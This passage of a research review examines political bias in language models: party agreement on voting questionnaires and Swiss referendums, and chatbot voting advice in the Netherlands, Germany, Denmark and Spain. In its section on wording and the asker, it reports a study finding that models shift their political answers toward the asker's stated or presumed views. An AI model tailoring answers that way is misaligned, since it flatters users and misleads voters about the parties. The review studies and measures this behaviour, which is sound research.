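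A sponsor's name can also help clarify what a motion means. A call to "review" asylum policy means something different coming from the PVV than from GroenLinks-PvdA, and a human member of parliament would take that into account. Limiting the test to unambiguous motions would separate this kind of inference from hostility to a party. Even so, the sponsor test is better evidence of unequal treatment than the agreement scores, because it attributes exactly the same proposals to every party.

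### Choosing between parties by name

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, tested what models associate with parties and leaders in India and the United States, without asking about policies. They showed six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus, pairs of sentences that differed only in the name, and asked which was more logically plausible. Some sentences used ordinary descriptions and others made extreme claims, such as "systemic embezzlement". They ran each prompt three times and varied the order of the names.

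The American results heavily favored the Democrats. The models made 600 positive and 43 negative associations with the Democrats, compared with 48 positive and 580 negative associations with the Republicans. In India, the governing Hindu-nationalist BJP drew both the most positive and the most negative associations, particularly in the set with extreme claims. Results also varied among BJP leaders. Associations with Narendra Modi, the prime minister, were fairly evenly balanced, while more than 70% of those with Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an earlier BJP prime minister, were positive.

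Kumar and colleagues suggest that models treat the BJP as India's most prominent and most controversial party. If so, the models may partly be choosing the name that appears most often in connection with power in their training data, whether the sentence is about vision or corruption. This would be closer to uneven knowledge of the parties than to support or opposition. Researchers could check this by comparing parties that people have written about in similar amounts.

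Kumar and colleagues also report "bias rates" of 91.6% to 100%. These sound worse than they are because the prompt asked models to choose between two sentences when usually neither was more plausible. A model had to refuse or choose a party, and any consistent choice counted as bias. Several models split exactly 50/50 between positive and negative associations. This would happen automatically if half the prompts were positive and the model always chose a name, though Kumar and colleagues interpret it as a sign of systematic bias. The design would not produce the American imbalance by itself, so that result is still striking.

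Results for European elections are less uniform. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) reports that several models generally favoured the left when choosing between left-wing and right-wing candidates. However, Mistral Large had no clear preference in Italy, Poland or Belgium, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had none in the Czech Republic or the Netherlands. In a country with many parties, a choice between left and right can also hide which parties a model would favour within each camp.

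### The Wahl-O-Mat in two languages

A questionnaire with every party's answers avoids that problem. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe tested GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT), DeepSeek's chat model and Grok 3 Mini on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from the 2025 German election. They gave each model every statement 100 times and counted how often its overall answer was identical to each party's, treating refusals as mismatches. The table shows the percentage of identical answers for the two models they tested in both languages.

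| Party | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 58 | 84 | 39 | 63 |
| SPD | 55 | 76 | 42 | 71 |
| The Left | 58 | 66 | 37 | 61 |
| FDP | 34 | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| CDU/CSU | 26 | 45 | 24 | 50 |
| AfD | 11 | 26 | 11 | 26 |

Grok, tested only in English, matched the Greens on 66% of the statements, the SPD on 63%, the CDU/CSU on 37% and the AfD on 11%. It showed this pattern even though the leadership of its developer, xAI, had said it wanted the model to be less "woke".

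The three left-leaning parties scored higher than the other three with both models and in both languages. Which of the three came first is less certain. In German, ChatGPT put the Greens ahead of the SPD by three statements out of 38, and DeepSeek put the SPD ahead by the same margin.

Switching from English to German raised every party's score, even though some of those parties usually disagree with each other. Kurtulus and Kruspe suggest that the German wording brings models closer to domestic party positions. A simpler explanation is that the models gave fewer neutral answers in German. A model that changes its answer on nuclear power from "neutral" to "agree" gains a match with every party in favour and loses very few, since parties seldom answer "neutral". Changing from "agree" to "disagree" would gain matches with some parties but lose them with others. Kurtulus and Kruspe did find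 that the models were neutral more often than the parties.

Agreement rates also depend on the scoring rule and are hard to interpret without it. GPT-3.5 matched the AfD on 26% of the German statements here, compared with 43.3% in the study by Batzner and colleagues, which used different statements and gave half credit when only the model or only the party was neutral.

### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

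The most serious challenge to the finding that models lean left comes from Switzerland, where voters decide on specific proposals several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real referendum proposals.

The questionnaire was Smartvote, a voting advice application from the 2023 parliamentary election. Barmettler put its 75 questions to the models in German, with arguments for and against each proposal, and used 67 of them in the analysis. He compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The possible answers were "yes" (100), "rather yes" (75), "rather no" (25) and "no" (0), and the agreement score was:

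agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference between answers / 100²)

Because the differences are squared, small ones lower the score only slightly. "Yes" against "rather yes" takes 6.25 points off that question, while "yes" against "no" takes off all 100.

All 66 models were close together, to the left of the Swiss parliament's average position. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing SVP. Chinese and Western models did not differ significantly, and neither did open and closed ones. The lean was significant in nine of 13 policy areas but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media.

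For the second test, Barmettler used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. He gave nine leading models the government's summary of each proposal and told them to vote yes or no. He compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the German summaries, which left eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

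To compare the two tests, the study ordered the six main parties from left to right and correlated that order with each model's agreement with each party. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right, and +1 means it rises steadily. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 in the referendums, although none of the eight referendum correlations was significant by itself. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points less in the referendums. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referendums.

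Even the distance from the radical right seems to have shrunk. If all eight models had agreed less with the SVP than with any other party, the average correlation could not have exceeded about 0.14, even if agreement with the other five parties had risen steadily from left to right. The actual average was higher, so at least some models must have agreed with the SVP as much as, or more than, with another party.

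Barmettler's main explanation is that people and models can easily agree with a principle and still reject a specific bill once they see what it involves. Left-wing Swiss parties recommend a yes vote more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less often without becoming right-wing. Grok and Mistral Large clearly fit this account. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general tendency to vote no cannot explain their results.

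The difference probably does not come from whether the questions are abstract or concrete. One Smartvote question asked about a concrete proposal, a Swiss national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions also asked for specific actions, and models still sided with the left. In addition, Barmettler's two tests covered different proposals. A better test would put the same proposals to a model twice, once as questionnaire items and once with the referendum summaries.

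Models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, many of which had probably been in the news before its training ended. Memorisation could explain the shift to the centre, because a model that always repeats the outcome will agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, and a centrist party will probably win more often than one on either flank. Barmettler acknowledges the problem but argues that memorisation would not explain the shift, on the mistaken ground that knowing the outcome does not determine which party a model agrees with.

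To test whether models were recalling results, Barmettler checked whether they matched the majority less often in referendums held after their release. Cohere's Command A fell from 80% to 75% and Llama 4 Maverick from 75% to 62.5%, but there were only eight later referendums for each. Memory can't explain Grok's answers, which matched the majority only 60.4% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it is hard to tell whether agreement with the majority reflects centrist views or memory of the results.

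### Wording, language and the person asking

Röttger and colleagues had already made a broader case against political questionnaires in 2024. They examined whether the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, gives stable results for language models. Models' answers could change when researchers rephrased a statement or let a model write freely instead of choosing an option.

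Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes*, measured how much models' answers change when the substance of a question stays the same. They took 24 questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of public opinion, with human translations into eight languages. They asked each question with the answer options in all 120 possible orders, labelled with letters or numbers, and with three different endings to the prompt, making 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. They first tested over thirty models on ten of the questions, then continued with the seven most consistent.

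The most consistent of them, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five options. This rose to 77% when Labat and colleagues combined "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". Large tuned models were more consistent than small models and base models, so it is unclear whether base models can be surveyed at all.

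The consistency of models' answers varied widely by question. Labat and colleagues measured it with entropy, which here is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and about 1.58 if it agrees, disagrees and stays neutral equally often. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11 on a question about paying taxes for the environment but 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure. A questionnaire's results could therefore be stable or nearly random depending on which kind of question it used. The choice of questions can affect how far left a model appears and how reliable that finding looks.

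*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) covers eight open models in 14 languages and concludes that a single run of the Political Compass Test is an unreliable measure of a model's position. Averaging over many slightly different versions of the test gives a stable estimate, but that estimate still depends on which languages are included. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral point as the choice of model did. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), even the direction of such language effects depends on the questionnaire.

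Some recent models are much less sensitive to language. In the Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the proposals, and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral on only 50.0%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. However, it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

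Who seems to be asking can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker added a sentence claiming to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

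Törnberg and Schimmel think that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, and that a bare survey question suggests a left-leaning academic. When they asked models who was probably behind such a question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the asker as a university researcher made almost no difference to the answers. This suggests that part of the usual left-leaning result comes from models tailoring their answers to the tester's presumed views, though a user who reveals nothing about their politics may get the same answers. Chen and colleagues, Kurtulus and Kruspe, and Barmettler did not vary the asker's identity, so it is unknown how much the answers would change for, say, a VVD or SVP voter.

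Chen and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that their results depend on wording. They repeated the Dutch and Norwegian tests with extra detail in the prompt, with the options in reverse order, and with other pairs of words such as "support" and "oppose". The small models changed a noticeable share of their votes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini rarely did. The models' positions on the map and the order of the parties hardly changed.

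Rewording is less likely to change the order of parties in a longer test. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 70% of motions and with another on 40%, and a new wording flips 10% of its votes at random. On average, its agreement with the first party falls to 66% and its agreement with the second rises to 42%. The gap narrows, but the order stays the same. Chance is unlikely to reverse that order across thousands of motions, but could do so much more easily in a quiz with 38 questions.

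This reply works only against random changes. Adding more motions will not help if the prompt pushes most answers in the same direction, as the conservative introduction did in the American test. All the rewordings also kept the basic task of casting a one-word vote on a short motion, with no sign of who was asking.

### Which results hold up

Models side more with left-wing and green parties than with the radical right on the Wahl-O-Mat, on Smartvote and on motions in three parliaments. This order also holds when researchers reword the voting prompt or switch between English and German.

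Models sided with the left on the Dutch parliamentary motions but not on the Swiss referendums, and the reason is still unclear. The referendum test used much newer models. The proposals also differed, because a referendum summary describes an actual law, whereas a motion can ask for something desirable without mentioning the cost. Running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the Dutch motions would show whether the newer models explain the difference. If they still sided with the left, the type of proposal or the models' memory of the referendum results would be the more likely explanation.

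Exact scores are much less reliable than the order of the parties. A party's percentage can change by 20 points or more with the language of the prompt, and it also depends on the scoring rule. The party in first place may lead by only a few statements. Claiming that a model "is" a Green or Social Democratic voter, or drawing any conclusion from a single answer, therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

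The penalty for right-wing sponsors is one of the stronger findings because it appeared in all three parliaments and hardly changed with the wording. But it comes from one study of older models, and several of the small models did not follow the pattern. The Indian results don't fit a left-right pattern, since the same party drew the most praise and the most blame.

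## What happens when voters ask a chatbot which party to choose

Voters are more likely to describe their own views to a chatbot and ask which party fits than to ask how it would vote on a parliamentary motion. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice and another 18.6% said they might, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). Among people aged 55 and over, 5.9% said they were likely to and 9.9% said they might.

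A model's opinions need not affect the voting advice it gives. A chatbot whose answers to a questionnaire mostly match the Greens' positions can still tell a conservative to vote for the CDU/CSU. Advice is also easier to grade than opinions. For example, if a voter agrees with the CDA on every issue, a chatbot that recommends the PVV is wrong.

### Four chatbots before the Dutch election

Eight days before the Dutch vote, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It gave the chatbots the political views of invented voters and asked for the three best parties for each voter. In *AP warns* (2025), the authority reported that either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. D66, the VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for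 the Animals came first much less often. The CDA, the SGP, DENK and the farmers' party BBB almost never did, even when a voter's views exactly matched one of these parties.

The authority used the statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, another Dutch voting advice application, to create profiles that fit the various parties. It then checked whether each chatbot's advice matched the party behind the profile (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 profiles for every party in parliament. With 15 parties, that makes 3,000, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. Both could be right if 1,500 was the number for each voting advice application. The total doesn't affect the expected shares as long as every party had the same number of profiles.

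DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that chatbots put the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%. If 15 parties have equal numbers of profiles, accurate advice would put each first in 6.7% of cases, so together these two came first more than four times as often as they should have.

These figures also limit how accurate the chatbots can have been. If they identified every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile correctly, those profiles would account for only 13.3 of the 56 percentage points. The other 42.7 points would have come from profiles of the other 13 parties, which made up 86.7% of the total. The chatbots therefore matched at least 49% of those parties' profiles to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbot with the 80% score was not the only cause, because if all four answered equally often, the other three still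 put one of the two parties first in about 48% of cases.

Some of the 15 parties had much more support than others. Polls at the time gave the PVV 20% and GroenLinks-PvdA 16%, according to GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*. Together that is 36%, 20 points less than the two parties received from the chatbots. Popularity also shouldn't have affected the answers, because the authority asked which parties fitted a particular profile, and the PVV doesn't fit a CDA voter any better because other people support it. The chatbots also missed the popularity of D66, which they seldom put first a week before it tied with the PVV for the most seats.

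The authority describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which the chatbots matched most left-wing, progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing, conservative ones to the PVV. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may treat a party on the voter's side of politics as "a safe choice" and can also fail to tell similar parties apart. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither explains why the chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since it is fairly new and gets less media coverage than many of its rivals.

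Recommending the wrong party can be a serious error even when that party is on the correct side of the political spectrum. The SGP resembles the PVV on immigration but not on economics, so an orthodox Protestant who is given the PVV instead of the SGP as first choice gets advice that fits their views on asylum but possibly not on many other issues.

In the Dutch test, the authority deliberately used the chatbots as a voter would, without supplying the parties' answers. The test therefore doesn't show whether the chatbots lacked information about the smaller parties' positions or had it and still favored bigger parties.

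Voting advice applications built on language models add further problems. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that one such tool was recommending parties that were not standing. Another, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. In his answers to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), interior minister Pieter Heerma told parliament that these tools remained unreliable even with very strict instructions, and that no Dutch body had the power to act against them. He added that he had spoken to AI companies, partly because of the authority's findings.

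### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Invented profiles have a weakness, because few real people agree with one party on everything. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Atkinson and Saproza instead used data on 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election, taken from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a large academic survey. The voters had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and public spending, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and had rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave this information to Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for.

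To judge the advice, they needed a measure of how well a party fits a voter. Political scientists call this congruence, and Atkinson and Saproza calculated it as:

congruence = −(sum over issues of [importance × distance between voter and party])

Perfect agreement gives a score of 0, and every disagreement lowers the score, by more on issues the voter considers important. With three issues, the lowest possible score is −150. The parties' positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, converted to the same 1-to-11 scale.

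The table shows an invented voter and three invented parties. Higher numbers mean lower taxes, less immigration and more priority for growth over climate.

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Conservative party | Radical-right party | Social democratic party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Climate and growth | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
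| Congruence | | | −7 | −21 | −50 |

The conservative party differs from the voter by one point on taxes and one on immigration, so its score is −(2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0) = −7. The radical-right party scores −(2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 3) = −21, and the social democrats score −50.

Suppose that this person voted for the social democrats and Gemini recommends the radical-right party. Following the advice would improve congruence by 29 points, from −50 to −21, but that is still 14 points lower than with the conservatives, who were a better match. Atkinson and Saproza measured both the gain and the shortfall, since advice can improve on someone's actual vote and still name the wrong party.

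On the first measure, Gemini did fairly well. Its advice would have raised congruence for just over half of the voters and lowered it for just over 12%, while just over a third were advised to choose the party they had voted for. The average gain was 7.84, roughly the same as moving 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of maximum importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and the least educated gained 32% more than the most educated. This is encouraging, because conventional voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics.

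These gains cover only three issues, and people also vote for other reasons. Someone may like a candidate, distrust a party after its time in government, or care most about pensions or Ukraine. Advice that appears to be a 29-point improvement could therefore be bad.

For a second, stricter measure, Atkinson and Saproza used the formula and the expert placements to find the best party for each voter, much as a voting advice application would. Gemini chose the same party for just under 70% of voters. However, it recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, around 600 more people than the expert model, which recommended it to about 19%. Just under 15% had actually voted for the party. Gemini recommended Die Linke (the Left) to under 2%, compared with 5% under the expert model, and hardly ever recommended BSW.

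Most mismatches stayed within the same ideological bloc. Gemini's extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom the expert model matched with Die Linke. The main exception was a significant group whom the expert model matched with the SPD and Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU.

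This resembles the Dutch result, with a difference on the right. The PVV was the largest party in the Dutch parliament when the authority ran its test, but the CDU/CSU had won the German election, so Gemini was not just choosing the biggest party on each side.

The AfD result is also the opposite of what the Wahl-O-Mat tests would suggest, since models in those tests agreed least with the AfD. The tests did not include Gemini 3 Flash, so its answers might differ. But a model that disagrees with a party may still recommend it to voters who agree with it.

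Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes but tested none of them. The AfD may appear more often in the training data than Die Linke and BSW. Gemini may also place parties differently from the experts. If it rates the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, more voters who want strict limits will seem closer to the AfD. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking Gemini to place all seven parties on the three scales and putting those numbers into the formula.

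A third possibility is that Gemini favors a party that takes a strong stand on the voter's side over a moderate one closer to the voter's own position, as people do in some theories of voting. This could explain why Gemini recommended the AfD to conservatives. But the same rule should have moved left-wing voters from the SPD to Die Linke, and the opposite happened, so it can't be the whole explanation.

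Atkinson and Saproza say they gave Gemini only people's preferences and priorities, but they list each person's actual vote among the columns they kept when preparing the files. If Gemini had access to that column, it may have copied some votes, which would make the match with people's real choices less informative. Copying would not explain the AfD's 29%, though, because only about half that many people had voted for it.

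The study covers only Gemini, and its users state their views with unusual precision. A real voter would probably write that rents are too high and that there are too many asylum seekers, without giving a number for either. Gemini would then have to work out the voter's position as well as the parties', which would make errors more likely.

### Recommendations in Denmark

Danish researchers studied both models' own answers and their advice, which allows a more direct comparison. In February and March 2026, around the time of the Danish general election, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, they first asked the models to respond to political statements from Danish candidate tests, which match voters with individual candidates. Their answers placed all the models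 at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each. This is a good compromise between the Dutch and German methods. Each profile has a known party, but candidates don't always follow the party line, so the profiles are less artificial than a party's official answers.

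The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first. The parties the chatbots favoured when advising voters were therefore not the ones their own answers most resembled.

The Danish results also complicate the idea that chatbots recommend the best-known parties. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest parties and has led many governments, while the Moderates date from 2022. Decades of Danish news in a model's training data should therefore mention Venstre far more often. Perhaps Venstre is harder to distinguish from other centre-right parties, while the Moderates are easier to identify because they have little competition in the centre. This explanation resembles van der Burgt's suggestion about Dutch parties,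 but nobody has tested it.

The university's summary gives no percentages for recommendations or refusals, so it is hard to tell whether the Danish imbalance was as large as the Dutch one, or whether the models that left out Venstre did so by a wide margin.

### Chatbots that decline to choose

Before the Spanish general election of 29 November 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights measured how often chatbots declined to give voting advice. They asked six assistants 61 questions in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,464 queries. Questions such as "Which party handles immigration best?" covered citizens' main concerns.

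According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), 82.2% of the chatbots' responses made no recommendation. Some of these described the parties without favouring one, some mentioned no parties and some refused outright. Another 7.7% offered several options depending on the user's priorities, and 10.2% directly recommended a party.

| Assistant | Direct recommendations |
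|---|---|
| Grok | 40.6% |
| ChatGPT | 14.3% |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overview | under 3% |
| Claude | under 1% |
| Gemini | under 1% |

An assistant's behaviour can change quickly. In a January run of the same experiment, ChatGPT recommended a party in more than 43% of cases. Its rate fell between runs, while Grok's rose by about five points. Any figure for how often chatbots give voting advice should therefore include the date and the product name.

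The researchers counted 280 recommendations in the 149 responses that chose a party, because one response could name several. The Socialists received 23.6% of them, the left-wing alliance Sumar 16.1%, the conservative PP 15.7%, Vox 10.4% and the left-wing Podemos 7.5%. The three left-wing parties together received 47.2%, compared with 26.1% for the PP and Vox. Ferran Lalueza, one of the researchers, said the January results had shown a clear progressive bias and the PP and Vox had since gained ground.

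These shares mostly reflect Grok's answers. Each assistant answered 244 queries, so Grok's 40.6% comes to about 99 responses, two-thirds of the responses that chose a party. Grok gave the Socialists and the PP around 20% each. ChatGPT was less balanced, and the Socialists apparently made up nearly half of its recommendations. The average over six assistants hides this difference, so it doesn't show what a voter who uses only ChatGPT would see.

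The Spanish questions also have no correct answer. The answer to "Which party has the most solid approach to housing?" depends on what the voter wants from housing policy, a point included in Claude's refusal to answer. Without a voter profile, there is no expected share for each party, so the lean towards the Socialists is harder to interpret than the Dutch result.

Chatbots still give voting advice. The Dutch and German researchers described a voter's views in detail and asked for a match, which a model may treat as a sorting task rather than a request for its opinion. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that it told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates in the American election even when users asked directly. The Dutch authority found that companies' measures against voting advice often failed. Gemini,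 for example, almost never chose a party in the Spanish test, but a Gemini model gave advice to thousands of German voters in the study from the same month.

### The 2024 European and American elections

To find out whether refusals depend on the country, researchers need to ask the same questions in several countries. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot four questions, including "Who should I vote for in European elections 2024?", in the main languages of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. They did this in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and ran a similar test before the American presidential election in November.

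Both chatbots refused to answer some of the election questions. The refusal rates varied substantially between countries and depended on whether the researchers used the public website or OpenAI's interface for programmers. Damião and colleagues ask whether companies' safeguards work as well in smaller countries and less widely used languages.

Refusals in the European and American tests can't be compared fairly because the questions were different. Refusals seem to have been a bigger problem in the European test, which asked about parties. Many of the American questions asked which issues mattered most, and these always received an answer. A chatbot that avoids naming parties can still explain that voters care about the economy. Comparing refusals on "Who should I vote for?" in both places would be a better test.

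The study mainly examines which political groups the answers mention. Its headline figure of about 4,360 queries refers almost entirely to search engines. The researchers collected 4,358 pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but only 205 chatbot answers. The 128 European chatbot answers were spread across two chatbots, five countries and four questions, or about three answers per combination, so the chatbot results are much less certain than those for search engines.

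Damião and colleagues sorted the parties and politicians into five families, from the radical left to the radical right. They compared each family's share of mentions with its share in opinion polls, in the previous election and in news coverage. The radical right's share of Google's mentions was far higher than all three, exceeding its share in the polls by 30 percentage points and its share of news coverage by 17.

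ChatGPT was more balanced. It also mentioned radical-right parties more than polls and past election results would suggest, but not more than the news did. Since this version of ChatGPT had no web access, it may have reflected how much journalists write about these parties. It mentioned the Greens more than most of the benchmarks predicted, and the mainstream left, the mainstream right and the radical left less, though the shortfalls were not statistically significant. In the American test, ChatGPT's mentions of the two parties differed only modestly from the benchmarks.

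Some of the European imbalance may come from the method of counting, which could make a chatbot appear to favour the radical right when it answers correctly. One question asked what the European Parliament parties are. A complete answer in 2024 would have listed seven political groups, two of which (ECR and ID) Damião and colleagues class as radical right. The radical right would then get 2/7 of the mentions, or 29%, compared with 20% in an even split between five party families.

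A mention is also much weaker than a recommendation. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were positive or negative, so "avoid extremists such as the AfD" would count as a mention of the AfD. They argue that visibility can influence voters regardless of tone, which may be true, but their results are best read as evidence of which parties chatbots mention. The Dutch, German and Danish studies are better evidence of which parties chatbots recommend.

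### Why a left-right score misses the problem

In the Dutch, German and Danish studies, chatbots concentrated their advice on a few parties across the political spectrum, at the expense of parties with similar positions. The favoured parties were often prominent, such as the PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA and the AfD, but the results for JA21 and the Danish Moderates show that prominence is only part of the explanation. Spain fits this pattern less well, because no party received even a quarter of the recommendations and the left did better than the right.

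Researchers who reduce a chatbot's advice to one average left-right score can easily miss that it sends voters to the wrong parties. For example, suppose there are five parties at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with 20 voters who match each party. An accurate chatbot recommends each party 20 times, so its average recommendation is 0. A second chatbot sends all the left-wing voters and half of the centrists to the party at −2, and everyone else to the party at 2. Its average is also 0, but it gives 60 of the 100 voters the wrong party and never recommends three of the five parties.

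Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the chatbots gave 25% of first places to GroenLinks-PvdA and 30% to the PVV. The two errors largely cancel out, so the chatbots might seem to lean slightly to the right. The effective number of parties, calculated from first places instead of seats, shows the problem much more clearly. Accurate advice for 15 equally common profiles would give a figure of 15. Even if the chatbots had divided the remaining 45% of first places equally between the other 13 parties, the figure would be only about 6. The actual figure must have been lower, because they almost never recommended the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK.

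In Germany, Gemini steered many conservative voters from the CDU/CSU to the more radical AfD, and many left-wing voters from Die Linke to the more moderate SPD. Both shifts move the average left-right score to the right, so a researcher who saw only that average would report only that Gemini leans right. Counting how many voters it sent to each bloc would hide most of both shifts, because the voters stayed within the same bloc.

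## The case that uneven training data explains the asymmetry

A chatbot that recommends the PVV to CDA voters may simply have been trained on much more text about the PVV. On this view, the error could arise without anyone training the model to prefer a party. Uneven training data could explain why the model describes one party's positions inaccurately and mistakes that party for a similar one that the data covers better. If the data is also more favourable to some parties, it could explain slant as well.

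Very strong evidence shows that models learn rare facts badly. There is less evidence about particular parties, and most of it measures how well models predict a party's writing, which is only loosely related to what they know about the party.

### Facts that models seldom read

The classic study is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For each quiz question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when 10,000 did.

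People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, those with few relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on the rare ones, which the model had already answered badly.

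When fewer than five documents mentioned both Dante and Florence, the number that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. So thousands of articles about a party's leadership quarrel will not teach a model what the party wants to do about housing.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared five collections of training text and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Companies that gather their data separately may therefore build models with gaps in knowledge about the same parties.

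Models have improved a lot since then. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to a name or date and asked it to supply what came next. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of them. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

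A recent model may therefore have been trained on text that states the position of a small party such as BBB and still fail to produce it when a voter asks. Calderon and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much models know about small parties, because every fact in their study appears in Wikipedia, and a small party's answer to one StemWijzer statement usually doesn't.

Models also did worse when they had to name the thing that came first in the original text, although they could pick it from a list just as well. An article will usually put the party's name first, as in "BBB opposes buying out farmers", so a voter who asks which party opposes the buyouts is asking the harder question. This might be one reason why chatbots that can describe a small party when asked about it by name still leave it out of their voting advice, though Calderon and colleagues did not test parties.

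These gaps are often hard to notice. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models tend to answer questions about rare topics with fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty.

### How much text each party has

To apply this to parties, researchers would ideally count the documents that mention each party together with each issue, but the available counts are much cruder. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) started with 6,846 members of government from around the world and looked for an article on each in both encyclopedias. Only 1,836, or 27%, had a matching pair, mostly because the others lacked an entry. Wikipedia alone would cover more, but opposition backbenchers are presumably less likely to have an article than members of government.

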